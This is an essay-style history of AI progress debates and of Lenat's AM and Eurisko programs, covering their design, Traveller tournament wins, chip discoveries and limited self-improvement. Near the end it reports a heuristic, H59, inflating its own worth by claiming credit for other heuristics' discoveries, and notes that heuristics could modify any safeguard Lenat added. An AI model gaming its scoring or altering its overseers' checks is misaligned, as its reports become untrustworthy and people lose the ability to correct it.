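At the Stanford symposium in 2000, Holland did not dispute that chips were improving exponentially, but he seemed convinced that the effectiveness of software was not doubling every 18 months or anything close to it, according to an attendee's notes published by Ceptual Institute. He compared machine intelligence to fusion power, which he thought had not succeeded after five decades and billions of dollars because the theory was not good enough. When Holland asked about Kurzweil's claim that something like Moore's law applied to software too, Kurzweil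 mentioned only better development tools. This is a weak answer because a programmer with good tools still has to know what to write.

Kurzweil and Moravec, when asked, both indicated that an intelligent program from a hundred years in the future could not run on a computer of 2000, because existing computers lacked the storage and speed. Storage is a real obstacle, but a lack of speed should only make the program slow. By Moravec's estimates, a 500-MIPS computer would be 200,000 times slower than a brain, so one second of thought would take a little over two days. Even that speed would be enough to show that the program worked.

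By the same calculation, researchers trying to write such a program would have to wait almost 23 years to observe one hour of its behaviour. Slow computers can therefore prevent them from finding a program that they could, in principle, run. This was the best argument for Moravec's position, and it fits his reply to Hanson that AI would take a lot of trial and error. It does not show how many trials researchers would need.

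In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier developed the objection about software in more detail. He accepted the hardware forecast and thought a cheap computer a million times faster than his own might be on sale in about 30 years. But people did not seem to write much better software as computers got faster, which he called the "Great Shame" of computer science. He had hated the Unix operating system in the 1970s, and the great hope of 2000 was Linux, which he regarded as Unix under another name.

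Lanier gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier, indexing had taken about an hour. On his new laptop, which was much faster in every way, the program had to run overnight. One reason was that disk capacity had grown more than the speed of the connections used to read the disks.

Another reason was that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the time needed to solve it. If the work quadruples when the size doubles, a computer a million times faster can only handle a problem a thousand times as large. If each additional item doubles the work, the same computer can only handle 20 more items. Lanier also blamed the need to keep old code compatible with new code, and the rush to release new versions. He called software brittle because it "breaks before it bends".

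Lanier's argument is convincing about operating systems and office programs, but they are not a good sample of AI. He admitted he was being slightly unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. Moravec had credited these successes, among others, to faster computers. Lanier complained that software requires perfection in a universe that "prefers statistics", but the speech programs had improved by using statistics.

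He also considered whether a neural network might grow large and fast enough through Moore's law to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. He argued that in every known example, the parts of a system that can change quickly can't change much. Germs soon adapt to new drugs, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw no evidence that faster chips would overcome these problems without further intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee.

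Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to take a huge amount of original design. Other researchers expected to need less, he wrote, because the founders of AI had planned small projects for computers weaker than a modern pocket calculator, and had naturally adopted theories of the mind that promised success with so little. The field therefore came to believe that a few simple principles would be enough when combined with either a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. He and Moravec could agree that weak computers had damaged AI, but Moravec thought good ideas had lacked the computing power they needed, while Yudkowsky thought the limits had encouraged researchers to adopt bad ideas.

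### Dividing progress between hardware and software

Holland and Lanier relied on their general impressions of software. For *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected existing records of how quickly programs had improved at various tasks, estimated how much of the improvement came from faster computers, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, published the study.

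| Task | Rate of improvement | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades | Unclear |
| Some planning problems with whole-number choices | Speed roughly doubled each year | None, as the tests used modern hardware |

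Overall, the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware.

The chess estimate shows how uncertain this division is. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, played versions of it that searched to different depths against each other. Each extra ply added about 200 rating points among weaker versions, but less among stronger ones. If every ply had been worth 200 points, faster hardware would have explained all the progress in computer chess between 1978 and 1989, and ten years of programming would have contributed nothing, which Grace found implausible. In a later comparison on equal hardware, a new version of the program Rybka was about 200 points stronger than the version that had led the field in 2006.

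Moravec attributed forty years of progress in chess to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-adjusted scores and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of lines a machine could examine. By Grace's figures, he gave hardware somewhat too much credit. Her results also count against Holland and Lanier, since software had improved steadily for decades in several fields. But these were tasks with clear measures of performance, and some of the examples were well known because they had improved so much. She warned that her measures tended to overestimate the progress people care about, such as how widely a speech recogniser works.

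A more direct test compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess program Stockfish. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that a good home computer became about eight times faster at running the program over that period, and that the old version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the new one. That is three doublings from hardware and five from software, so by this count hardware contributed three-eighths of the progress. The writer's own estimate of hardware's share, based on ratings, was 30 to 50 per cent.

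The result also depends on the computer used for the test, because programmers write for the machines they have. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches to measure this. In the first, the old program runs on an old computer, and the new program gets only as much computing as it needs to win. In the second, the new program runs on a new computer, and the old program gets as much computing as it needs to win. If the new program's advantage is much larger in the second match, part of the apparent improvement in software is adaptation to bigger computers.

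Machine learning researchers usually measure progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to achieve the same result. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in data and training techniques as well as algorithms. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This is much faster than the 18 months Holland had doubted, although a program that needs half the computation isn't twice as capable. They also found that growth in computation had contributed more to the models' improvement than better methods had.

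Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published work still left the total below a hundredfold. Most of the gain they eventually explained came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, so it was much smaller in small models.

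This supports part of Moravec's argument, because researchers with small computers could easily have overlooked how good the transformer was. It also supports Holland, because bigger computers would have achieved much less if nobody had invented the transformer. For a method like this, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the progress came from hardware.

### Learning programs after 2000

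For more than a decade after Moravec's article, progress in machine learning only modestly supported his argument. Grace's 2013 study found that gains in percentage accuracy had been shrinking steeply, though progress in some vision tasks had recently been faster. AI Impacts later warned that her findings had not been updated and that progress in machine learning had sped up by 2017.

The turning point for computer vision came in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. Allowed five guesses per photograph, it missed the right label about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best entry. The network was similar to those that had read cheques in the 1990s, but larger, and the team trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. This is very close to what Moravec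 had described, since an old approach that had seemed unpromising worked once computers were fast enough for the network to learn. But the network also learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled by hand, and nobody had a collection like that in 2000.

Language models are even better evidence that more computation can produce broader abilities. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had almost the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many adjustable numbers. Given a few examples of a task, such as translating a sentence or answering a question, GPT-3 could often do it without further training. GPT-2 was much worse at this. OpenAI did not write a separate program for each ability, so Dreyfus's comparison with an ape climbing a tree fits these models less well than it fits Deep Blue.

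Companies greatly increased their spending on computing, whereas Moravec had thought that AI research would have to wait for computing to become cheap. Sevilla and Roldán estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that the computation used in training had grown at that rate since 2010. If computing prices fell tenfold every four years, as Grace estimated in 2015, a fixed budget would have bought only 1.8 times as much computation each year. The remaining factor of about 2.5 came mostly from bigger budgets and longer training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, five times the price of the supercomputer that Moravec thought nobody would devote to creating one artificial human. Moravec's price curve left out this spending, so it could not have been used to predict when such models would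 appear.

Holland was right that chips would not be enough without new ideas, but wrong that researchers would not get far without a much better theory of intelligence. Researchers still cannot explain in detail how a trained language model produces most of its answers. Lanier's complaints about ordinary software remain reasonable, but they proved a poor guide to programs that learn. Yudkowsky's view of design has fared worst so far. A working miniature language model takes only a few hundred lines of code, and the full-sized models are much closer to a few principles combined with a lot of hardware and text than to the intricate architecture he had in mind. Companies employ large teams to prepare the data and keep the training running, but this is mostly not the original design work he meant.

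The results are still uneven. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many tests. Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering. Researchers still disagree about how near general intelligence is, partly because they disagree about how much more can be gained from computation. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Some of them may have changed their minds since, as models have improved a great deal. Their answers also don't show when they expected general intelligence to arrive, because someone who thinks that an idea is missing can still expect another researcher to find it soon.

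## How Eurisko worked and what it achieved

Eurisko ran on office workstations in the early 1980s, so it appealed more to people such as Yudkowsky, who thought progress depended on the right design, than to those waiting for faster computers. Yudkowsky praised it as a seed AI, but whether it deserved that praise depends on how much of the work it did itself. Lenat, then at Stanford University, supplied most of its knowledge and checked its results each morning.

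### AM, the program before Eurisko

As a graduate student in the 1970s, Lenat wrote a program called Beings, in which about a hundred small routines each acted as an expert. He set them to write a well-known MIT program that learned to recognise arches made of blocks. They succeeded perfectly but could do nothing else, because Lenat had given each expert only the facts it needed for that job. He told Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, that knowing his exact goal had made it too easy to reach. He then decided to try a program with no set goal.

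Lenat chose elementary mathematics, where a researcher can play with ideas without knowing where they will lead. He described the resulting program, AM (Automated Mathematician), in his doctoral thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976). The program started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as "equality" and "union", and 243 heuristics for exploring them. One heuristic was to find examples of any new concept. Another was to try a more general version of a concept that had very few examples.

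AM made new concepts mainly by editing short pieces of code in Lisp, the programming language it was written in. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, gives the example of a procedure for testing whether two sets are equal:

1. If both sets are empty, answer yes.
2. Choose an element of the first set. If there isn't one, answer no.
3. Check that the second set contains the same element. If it doesn't, answer no.
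4. Remove the element from both sets and start again.

Two sets chosen at random are rarely equal, so a heuristic led AM to generalise the test by dropping step 3 and changing step 4 to remove any one element from each set. The new test answers yes if both sets run out at the same time, which happens when they have the same number of elements. This gave AM the concept of number.

AM went on to addition, multiplication and divisors. A heuristic for examining extreme cases led it to numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes. It also conjectured that every number can be broken down into primes in only one way, a central theorem of arithmetic. Lenat later attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic. He had given it the concept of a "bag", a collection that can contain the same item more than once, which is a natural way to represent the numbers in a sum.

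In one one-hour run, AM defined 200 new concepts, about half of them reasonable. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts then fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent, as AM turned to ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers. He added some new ones by hand, which helped slightly. A better program would have to find its own new heuristics whenever it entered a new field, and he hoped it could do this by treating heuristics as one more kind of concept to explore. He began work on Eurisko in 1976.

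For several years the results were terrible. Lenat eventually concluded that AM had worked because of a close relationship between Lisp and mathematics, and wrote that this made its success look "much more like a fluke". Many useful mathematical ideas can be written as very short pieces of Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another useful idea. A heuristic could take up more than a page of code, and a small change to that much code usually breaks it.

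Lenat solved the problem by dividing each heuristic into many small, labelled parts. As the average part shrank from 60 lines of code to 3, changes began to produce useful heuristics again. Eurisko later proposed some of the divisions itself, but its ability to invent heuristics came mostly from a notation Lenat had spent years getting right.

### Units, agendas and loops

Lenat, in *EURISKO*, a paper published in 1983, describes the program's design. Eurisko stored each concept as a unit, which is like a form with labelled slots to fill in. This is part of its unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game:

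| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Defensive weapon, offensive weapon, physical game object | The classes it belongs to |
| Worth | 100, originally 500 | How useful the gun is on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400, originally 500 | How useful the unit has been to Eurisko |
| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo | Another unit, which lists the gun's chances of hitting |
| MyCreator | DLenat | Who or what created the unit |

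Worth scores ran from 0 to 1,000. The gun's score fell because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be safe from it. The unit's own score fell because Eurisko had spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and found little of interest.

Eurisko's work consisted of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. Each task had a priority based on a list of reasons. One task, to work out what a newly designed electronic device did, had a priority of 743 because the device was taking up a lot of memory, Eurisko had no data on it yet, and work on a related device required the answer.

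AM kept all its tasks on one list, called an agenda. Eurisko had a separate agenda for each broad topic, such as games or number theory, so it would keep working on a topic through dull periods. Lenat thought human researchers did the same, and that anyone who left a field as soon as it slowed down would make only superficial discoveries.

Eurisko ran three loops, one inside another. Each loop selected something to do, did it and reviewed the outcome.

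- **Topics.** The outer loop chose a topic and worked on its agenda for anything from a few minutes to, rarely, several days.
- **Tasks.** The middle loop took the task with the highest priority and checked whether the reasons for it still held. If its priority dropped below that of the next task, it went back on the agenda. After running a task, Eurisko recorded the time and memory used and how many heuristics had succeeded. A task that failed usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might make it possible.
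- **Heuristics.** The inner loop collected the heuristics attached to the concept in question, or to more general concepts, and applied those that were relevant. Each took about a minute.

Each heuristic was also a unit, with slots for a quick test of whether it might be relevant, a slower test of whether it was, the actions to take, and a record of past successes and failures. One heuristic could therefore examine or alter another just as it could a number or a weapon. Lenat also stored the loops as units so that Eurisko could improve them, but its attempts always caused bugs.

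The path from a heuristic to a new concept could go like this:

1. A very general heuristic looks for units with two slots that can hold the same type of thing. The unit for mathematical functions has two such slots, for the first input and the second input.
2. It creates a new heuristic, which says that if an interesting function f takes two inputs of the same type, Eurisko should study what happens when they are equal. In symbols, it should define g(a) = f(a, a).
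3. Multiplication takes two numbers, so the new heuristic applies and defines g(a) = a × a.
4. Eurisko creates a unit for g and collects examples, such as 1, 4, 9 and 16. It now has the concept of squaring a number.

The same heuristic turns addition into doubling. When it is applied to subtraction, the answer is always 0, which suggests the conjecture that any number minus itself is 0.

However, AM already had the heuristic that Eurisko created in step 2. AM could not create heuristics, so Lenat must have written it himself, and Eurisko only rediscovered it. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) reports that Eurisko produced more than 300 heuristics about heuristics, compared with 25 that people had added by hand since its development, but we cannot tell from the total how many were good.

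Eurisko could discard some of its bad ideas. In one case it generalised a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in the quick test of whether it was relevant. The new version passed this test much more often than the original but was actually relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and created several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each of these only some chance of being followed, recorded how they performed, and eventually kept two.

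### Designing a fleet

Eurisko became famous for winning at Traveller, a science-fiction game published by Game Designers' Workshop. In the game's Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Adding armour to a ship, for example, made it safer but also heavier and less agile.

Each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly 10 possible values each, so there were about 10⁵⁰ possible ship designs. A fleet could contain up to 100 different designs. No computer could try them all, but a computer could easily simulate a battle between two fleets. Most battles involved little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

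Lenat had never played Traveller or seen anyone play it. In June 1981 he began entering the rules by hand as 146 units, each about half a page long. They covered weapons, kinds of damage, fleets, and general ideas such as playing a game and running a simulation. He also added three heuristics for managing simulated battles, which checked whether a battle had ended, predicted a winner when one side kept getting stronger, and detected stalemates.

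He gave Eurisko a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each fairly fast, with moderate armour, some small weapons and one enormous gun. This looked like a good design. The game's designers had concluded from a detailed mathematical model that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships, and most players in the tournament brought something similar.

Eurisko improved the fleet by repeating a cycle:

1. It changed the number of ships, their size, their weapons or some other feature, and rejected any fleet that broke the rules.
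2. It simulated a battle against another fleet, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It compared the two fleets and wrote several general rules, each of which would have picked the winner.
4. It tested the rules on records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.
5. It used the rules that came through to guide later changes.

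The early changes were random. After a while Eurisko found that more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour were all better. Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles.

Eurisko's most general finding was that the best choice for almost every feature was nearly extreme. The main ships had an agility rating of 2, just above the minimum. They carried one of each type of small weapon instead of none or many. The fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100. Once Eurisko had turned this pattern into a heuristic, it could go straight to nearly extreme values, which made the search much faster.

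Of the 96 ships, 75 were slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missile weapons. Most also carried a single laser, which was useless as a weapon but absorbed damage because of an unrealistic rule for distributing hits.

The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship too agile for normal warships to hit. The design began as a lifeboat that was the only survivor of a hopeless fleet in a simulated battle. In case an opponent had a similar ship, Eurisko looked for a way to destroy it and came up with an unarmoured ship with the largest possible computer and one huge weapon. Players usually ignored this weapon because its beam glanced off armour, but it was very easy to aim.

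### The tournament of 1981

Lenat entered the fleet in the national championship at San Mateo, California, on the weekend of 4 July 1981. The first battle went like this:

| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

In the first exchange Eurisko lost three ships for every one it sank, but it lost only 16 per cent of its fleet, while its opponent lost 25 per cent. Each loss also reduced that side's firepower, so Eurisko's advantage grew. The fifth exchange destroyed the last opposing ship.

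The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Later opponents gave up after one or two exchanges. In the final, Lenat used the unhittable ship as a threat. He explained that if Eurisko's fleet were losing, he could withdraw every other ship for repairs, leave that one at the front, and start again once the repairs were complete. He could repeat this until he was winning. His opponent worked this out and surrendered.

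That opponent's fleet was similar to Eurisko's, though less extreme, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. Someone else had therefore found much the same design without Eurisko. Lenat's only obvious advantage in the final was the unhittable ship, which was in his fleet partly because of his own judgement. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982), by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, says that Lenat noticed the surviving lifeboat one morning while reading the night's results. Eurisko had underrated its importance, so he made sure that the final fleet included one.

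### New rules and a second win

The organisers changed the rules to remove the oddities Eurisko had exploited. For example, they banned repairs during a battle, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless.

They also closed two loopholes related to the heuristic about making both inputs of a function equal, which in fleet design meant using one ship for two jobs. Fighters normally travelled to battle aboard a carrier, but Eurisko's had just enough equipment to transport themselves and jettisoned it on arrival. Lenat wrote that Eurisko found this trick more or less by accident and failed to recognise its value. The second loophole involved the rule that every fleet keep some fuel ships behind the lines. Lenat's fleet used warships as its fuel ships and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. He credited the heuristic with this idea but wrote that it "caused us to consider" the design,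 so it isn't clear how much Eurisko contributed.

Eurisko's fleet won a regional tournament in February 1982, which was a harder test of its design rules because the organisers announced a dozen changes to the game only a couple of days beforehand. Battles would now last at most 40 exchanges of fire, and the player who did the most damage, measured in money, would win. Eurisko again looked for nearly extreme designs and found almost the opposite of its lifeboat, a large ship with huge weapons and no defences. A player could buy 40 of them and send one forward in each exchange. The enemy would sink each ship, but the damage it did would be worth far more than the ship itself, because most of a ship's cost was normally in its defences.

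It also won the national championship in Baltimore that July. Most of the ships in this fleet were very fast and had no armour, whereas those of 1981 had been slow and heavily armoured. The new rules had new loopholes, including one that rewarded a damaged ship for sinking itself so it would not slow the rest of the fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stopped entering.

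The 1982 wins are better evidence than the first win that Eurisko had learned something reusable. It had needed weeks to develop its first fleet, but only two days to produce a winner for the regional tournament. Lenat and his colleagues attributed the faster result to its heuristics, most of which still applied when the old designs had become illegal or useless. But Lenat had also learned a lot about the game by then. Nobody ran Eurisko on the new rules without the old heuristics, so we can't separate the two effects.

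### Lenat's share of the win

By the time Lenat wrote the 1983 paper, Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours of computing time on fleet design. He reported reviewing its results after about every 12 hours of running, which would make about a hundred reviews. Each time, he deleted heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked.

Lenat therefore credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules, and recognised the importance of most of them. Lenat recognised the rest, and sometimes caught errors that would have wasted huge amounts of computing time before Eurisko corrected them.

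The percentages are only his impression. He gave them just after describing how he culled the heuristics, and didn't say whether they also covered writing the program, entering the 146 units and choosing the starting fleet. Nobody tested whether Eurisko could have won without the daily culling. His account is still more useful than the usual short version, in which a program beat all the human players, because it shows that a person selected the program's ideas throughout.

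Lenat wrote that Eurisko had discovered "unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers had failed to foresee, rather than fundamental principles of ship design. Under one rule, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100, and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people aboard, so it had no effect on the ship.

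Human players had mostly copied what works in real life, and so built the sort of fleets the designers expected. Eurisko had no common sense and therefore few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. This helped it in a game that nobody had explored thoroughly and whose rules only roughly modeled the world. Lenat suggested that people might know the program had "arrived" when it first failed to win the tournament.

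### Mathematics again

Eurisko also worked on set theory and number theory, the subjects AM had explored. It started with about 200 mathematical concepts. Lenat, Herbert Simon and the mathematician Woody Bledsoe had condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50.

After about 500 hours, Eurisko had considered another thousand concepts and judged 200 of them interesting. Lenat confirmed that people who inspected them agreed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new types of slot. One of the heuristics was that if Eurisko was going to use an inverse function even once, it was usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko had multiplied numbers easily but spent a very long time on the reverse problem of finding all the ways to factor a number. Lenat wrote that the program would have run better if it had had this heuristic from the beginning.

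However, Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. AM had lacked such heuristics, and Lenat had built Eurisko mainly to find them. He suggested that great mathematicians had explored the subject for so long that little was left that was easy to find. He also thought the cause might be the rigid, traditional way he had represented mathematical knowledge. If so, Eurisko's success depended on a person choosing a good representation for each new field.

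### Three-dimensional chips

In July 1981 Lenat began working with William Sutherland, who knew about both AI and electronics, and James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer who had recently made some of the first chips with working parts stacked in layers. No one was an expert on designing such chips yet, so no one could give a program the right heuristics.

The researchers tried three approaches. In the first, Eurisko combined regions of semiconductor and simulated the electric charges moving through them. It soon produced several standard components, including the diode and two kinds of transistor. This was unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen the basic parts and operations so that these components would be easy to find.

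For the second approach, the researchers treated a device as a stack of equal-sized tiles. Each tile was metal, insulator, one of two types of treated silicon, or untreated silicon that could carry a current depending on the neighbouring tiles. Eurisko tried combinations without guidance. In a week-long run, it found a remarkably small design for a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The researchers couldn't see why the design should work until they built a model from bathroom tiles. While changing its own code, Eurisko had introduced a bug that made it treat the left and right edges of the device as joined, with one of them upside down. The circuit would therefore work only on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist, and was too expensive to manufacture.

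In the third approach, about a hundred heuristics guided the search. One of them, to make a device more symmetrical, produced all the early successes. Eurisko started with an ordinary transistor, in which a piece of metal above a silicon channel switches the current on and off. Adding a second piece of metal below the channel produced a device that computed "or", because either piece could switch it on. Six of the first twelve designs were valuable.

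One of the six was a design Gibbons had already invented independently. The best, which was new to the researchers, had four treated regions arranged in a cross around a central channel, with metal above and below. It computed two logical functions at once by letting two kinds of current cross in the same thin layer, which the researchers found very unintuitive. Gibbons made working examples in his laboratory in April 1982.

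This is Eurisko's strongest result outside Traveller because the device worked physically as well as in simulation. However, the device was very small, with only seven regions. A new building block is useful, but it is far from the design of a complete chip. Stefik and de Kleer also credited the program with several novel devices in *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD* (1983), but they were not fully independent judges, since Lenat had thanked both men for discussions that influenced his work.

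The figures for how much the heuristics helped are unreliable. Lenat and his colleagues wrote that thousands of hours of unguided search had convinced them that fewer than one design in a billion was good, but elsewhere in the same article they put the rate at one in 10,000. They can't have measured the lower rate, because Eurisko took 0.9 seconds to produce each unguided design and would have needed 250,000 hours to produce a billion.

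With heuristics, each design took about 30 seconds and one in 10 was valuable. If only one in 10,000 unguided designs really was valuable, the heuristics cut the average time to find a valuable design from two and a half hours to five minutes, a thirtyfold improvement. But Lenat wrote in 1983 that only about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device, so the early success rate may not have lasted.

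### Where the method worked

Lenat also tried Eurisko on simulated evolution, other games, Lisp programming and the study of heuristics itself. Simulated animals hardly improved through random mutation, but improved quickly when heuristics linked related changes. For example, one animal acquired thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. Eurisko also learned to apply general game strategies to Go, though it never played very well.

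Eurisko did best at Traveller and chip design, and Lenat tried to explain what the two had in common. People had explored neither field thoroughly. There were too many possible designs to search exhaustively, but good ones were common enough for heuristics to find. The computer could also test each idea by simulation, without waiting for a person to do an experiment. Lenat admitted that this explanation was circular, because he had worked out the conditions from the same successes and failures they were meant to explain.

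Few fields met the last condition in 1983. Lenat named mathematics, games, programming and "precious few others", along with small parts of other subjects. He also pointed out that a simulator limits what a program can discover. With a simulator built on Newton's physics, Eurisko might rediscover Newton's laws or Lagrange's equivalent eighteenth-century equations. It could never discover Einstein's laws, because they would be false in the simulator.

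## Whether Eurisko showed that an AI could improve itself

Yudkowsky called Eurisko "the best existing example of a seed AI" almost twenty years after its best-known successes, without having seen its source code. A seed AI has to improve itself and then use the improvement to make further ones. Lenat's papers describe how far Eurisko got, and they support a weaker claim than its admirers made.

### How Eurisko's reputation grew

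K. Eric Drexler used Eurisko in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book about nanotechnology, as an example of the AI programs he expected to speed up engineering long before any program could pass for a person. He explained that its heuristics proposed and rated other heuristics, so the program evolved better ways of working. He also mentioned that some heuristics had behaved like parasites, and he credited the Traveller victory to a person and a program working together.

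Yudkowsky (1999) made a stronger claim in *EURISKO article obtained*, a mailing-list message of 7 December. He called Eurisko "the current record holder in seed AI" and added that it had held the record since 1982, "God help us all". He had been looking for one of Lenat's articles since he was about fourteen, because he wanted to know whether secondhand accounts had left out any of the design's fundamental ideas. Another enthusiast had just helped him get a copy. He was still looking for the source code, although he knew where to find a paper printout of it.

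The article was "The Nature of Heuristics", Lenat's 1982 paper on the theory behind the program. Lenat described the program itself, and most of its failures, in a 1983 paper. So Yudkowsky had evidently ranked Eurisko above every other program based on other people's summaries.

In his plan for reaching the Singularity, Yudkowsky considered a program's performance promising if it did "at least one thing a human hasn't done", because that could make it profitable. Eurisko had done so in fields ranging from games to chip design. He thought that just matching Eurisko would be enough for the first stages of his AI industry, and that if its source code were available, "there'd be a thousand programmers playing with it right now".

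His test is reasonable for a product but is little use for judging a seed AI. Chinook's tables of checkers positions also contained results that no person had worked out, and nobody thought Chinook was improving itself. The editors of the wiki at LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded, later made a more relevant claim when they called Eurisko "one of the first recursively self-improving systems".

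### What Eurisko improved

Eurisko improved its designs. Its fleets won at Traveller, and one of its circuits worked in the laboratory. But a program can find better designs without changing its method. Deep Blue, for example, found better moves by searching for longer, but this did not make it better at searching.

Eurisko also improved the rules it used to find designs, to a limited degree. The best example is the rule about choosing nearly extreme values, which made later searches faster and still worked after the tournament's organisers changed the game. Eurisko sometimes improved its own notation too. When it began designing chips, the slot that listed a device's parts filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. A heuristic detected that this slot was much fuller than average and proposed splitting it. Eurisko replaced it with slots for gates, wires and different kinds of silicon,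 so that later heuristics could handle each kind separately. Lenat considered such changes to the notation among the most important things the program could do in the long run, but they were rare.

Improving rules took much more work than improving designs. Eurisko could test a new fleet by simulating some battles, but to test a new rule for designing fleets, it might have to create a dozen fleets with the rule and test them all. Lenat estimated that this took about ten times as much effort. He preferred to treat all heuristics alike, but Eurisko put those that could work on other heuristics in a separate class, mainly for what he called aesthetic reasons. It then kept the class because it found that these heuristics usually took much longer to run on other heuristics than on ordinary concepts.

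Eurisko's most general rules were the least useful. Lenat had given it the standard all-purpose methods of AI, such as hill climbing, which repeatedly makes whatever small change helps most. Few of these methods produced a useful result, so their scores fell. He found it more efficient to write a specific heuristic for each new situation. This weakens the case for seeing Eurisko as a step towards general intelligence, because the knowledge that helped it most applied to the fewest problems.

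Rewriting the program itself was harder still. Lenat tried to make this possible by giving Eurisko units that described 200 common Lisp functions and about half of its own. Two of the Lisp functions were EQUAL, which tests whether two pieces of data have the same contents, and EQ, which tests whether they are the very same object in the computer's memory. Two copies of a novel are EQUAL but not EQ. What followed shows both what Eurisko could do with its own code and why it did not get far:

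1. Eurisko collected examples of both tests and correctly conjectured that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL.
2. A heuristic suggested putting an EQ test at the start of EQUAL to make it faster. Lenat was surprised when this worked. It had exposed a small fault in that version of Lisp, which programmers then fixed.
3. Eurisko looked through its own code for places where it could swap the two functions. Most replacements of EQ by EQUAL were useless, and most replacements of EQUAL by EQ caused bugs. A few swaps were real improvements.
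4. It went on to study data for which the two tests always agree, and so discovered atoms, the basic symbols of Lisp. It then began overwriting parts of these symbols, which wrecked the system it was running on.

Eurisko made a few small improvements to its own code. It also occasionally put together a new procedure for deciding which heuristics to check and in what order. But whenever it changed the main loops that controlled its work, it introduced bugs, which Lenat attributed to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

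As with heuristics, Eurisko succeeded in changing functions only when Lenat had already divided them into short, labelled pieces. If a piece belonged in the slot for defining new concepts, for instance, Eurisko had information about its usual format, its purpose and roughly how long it should take to run, and could use this to make sensible changes. It had no such information about an ordinary page of code, so the parts of itself that it could improve were mostly those a person had prepared.

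### Heuristics that gained worth without useful work

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the highest possible score. Lenat was excited but could not see what was good about it. When he monitored it closely, he found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit for other heuristics' work.

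This kind of fault was particularly hard to prevent because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could change any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the program in a protected "meta-level" that the rest could not modify.

Another heuristic, which came from what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", was that all machine-created heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. This heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

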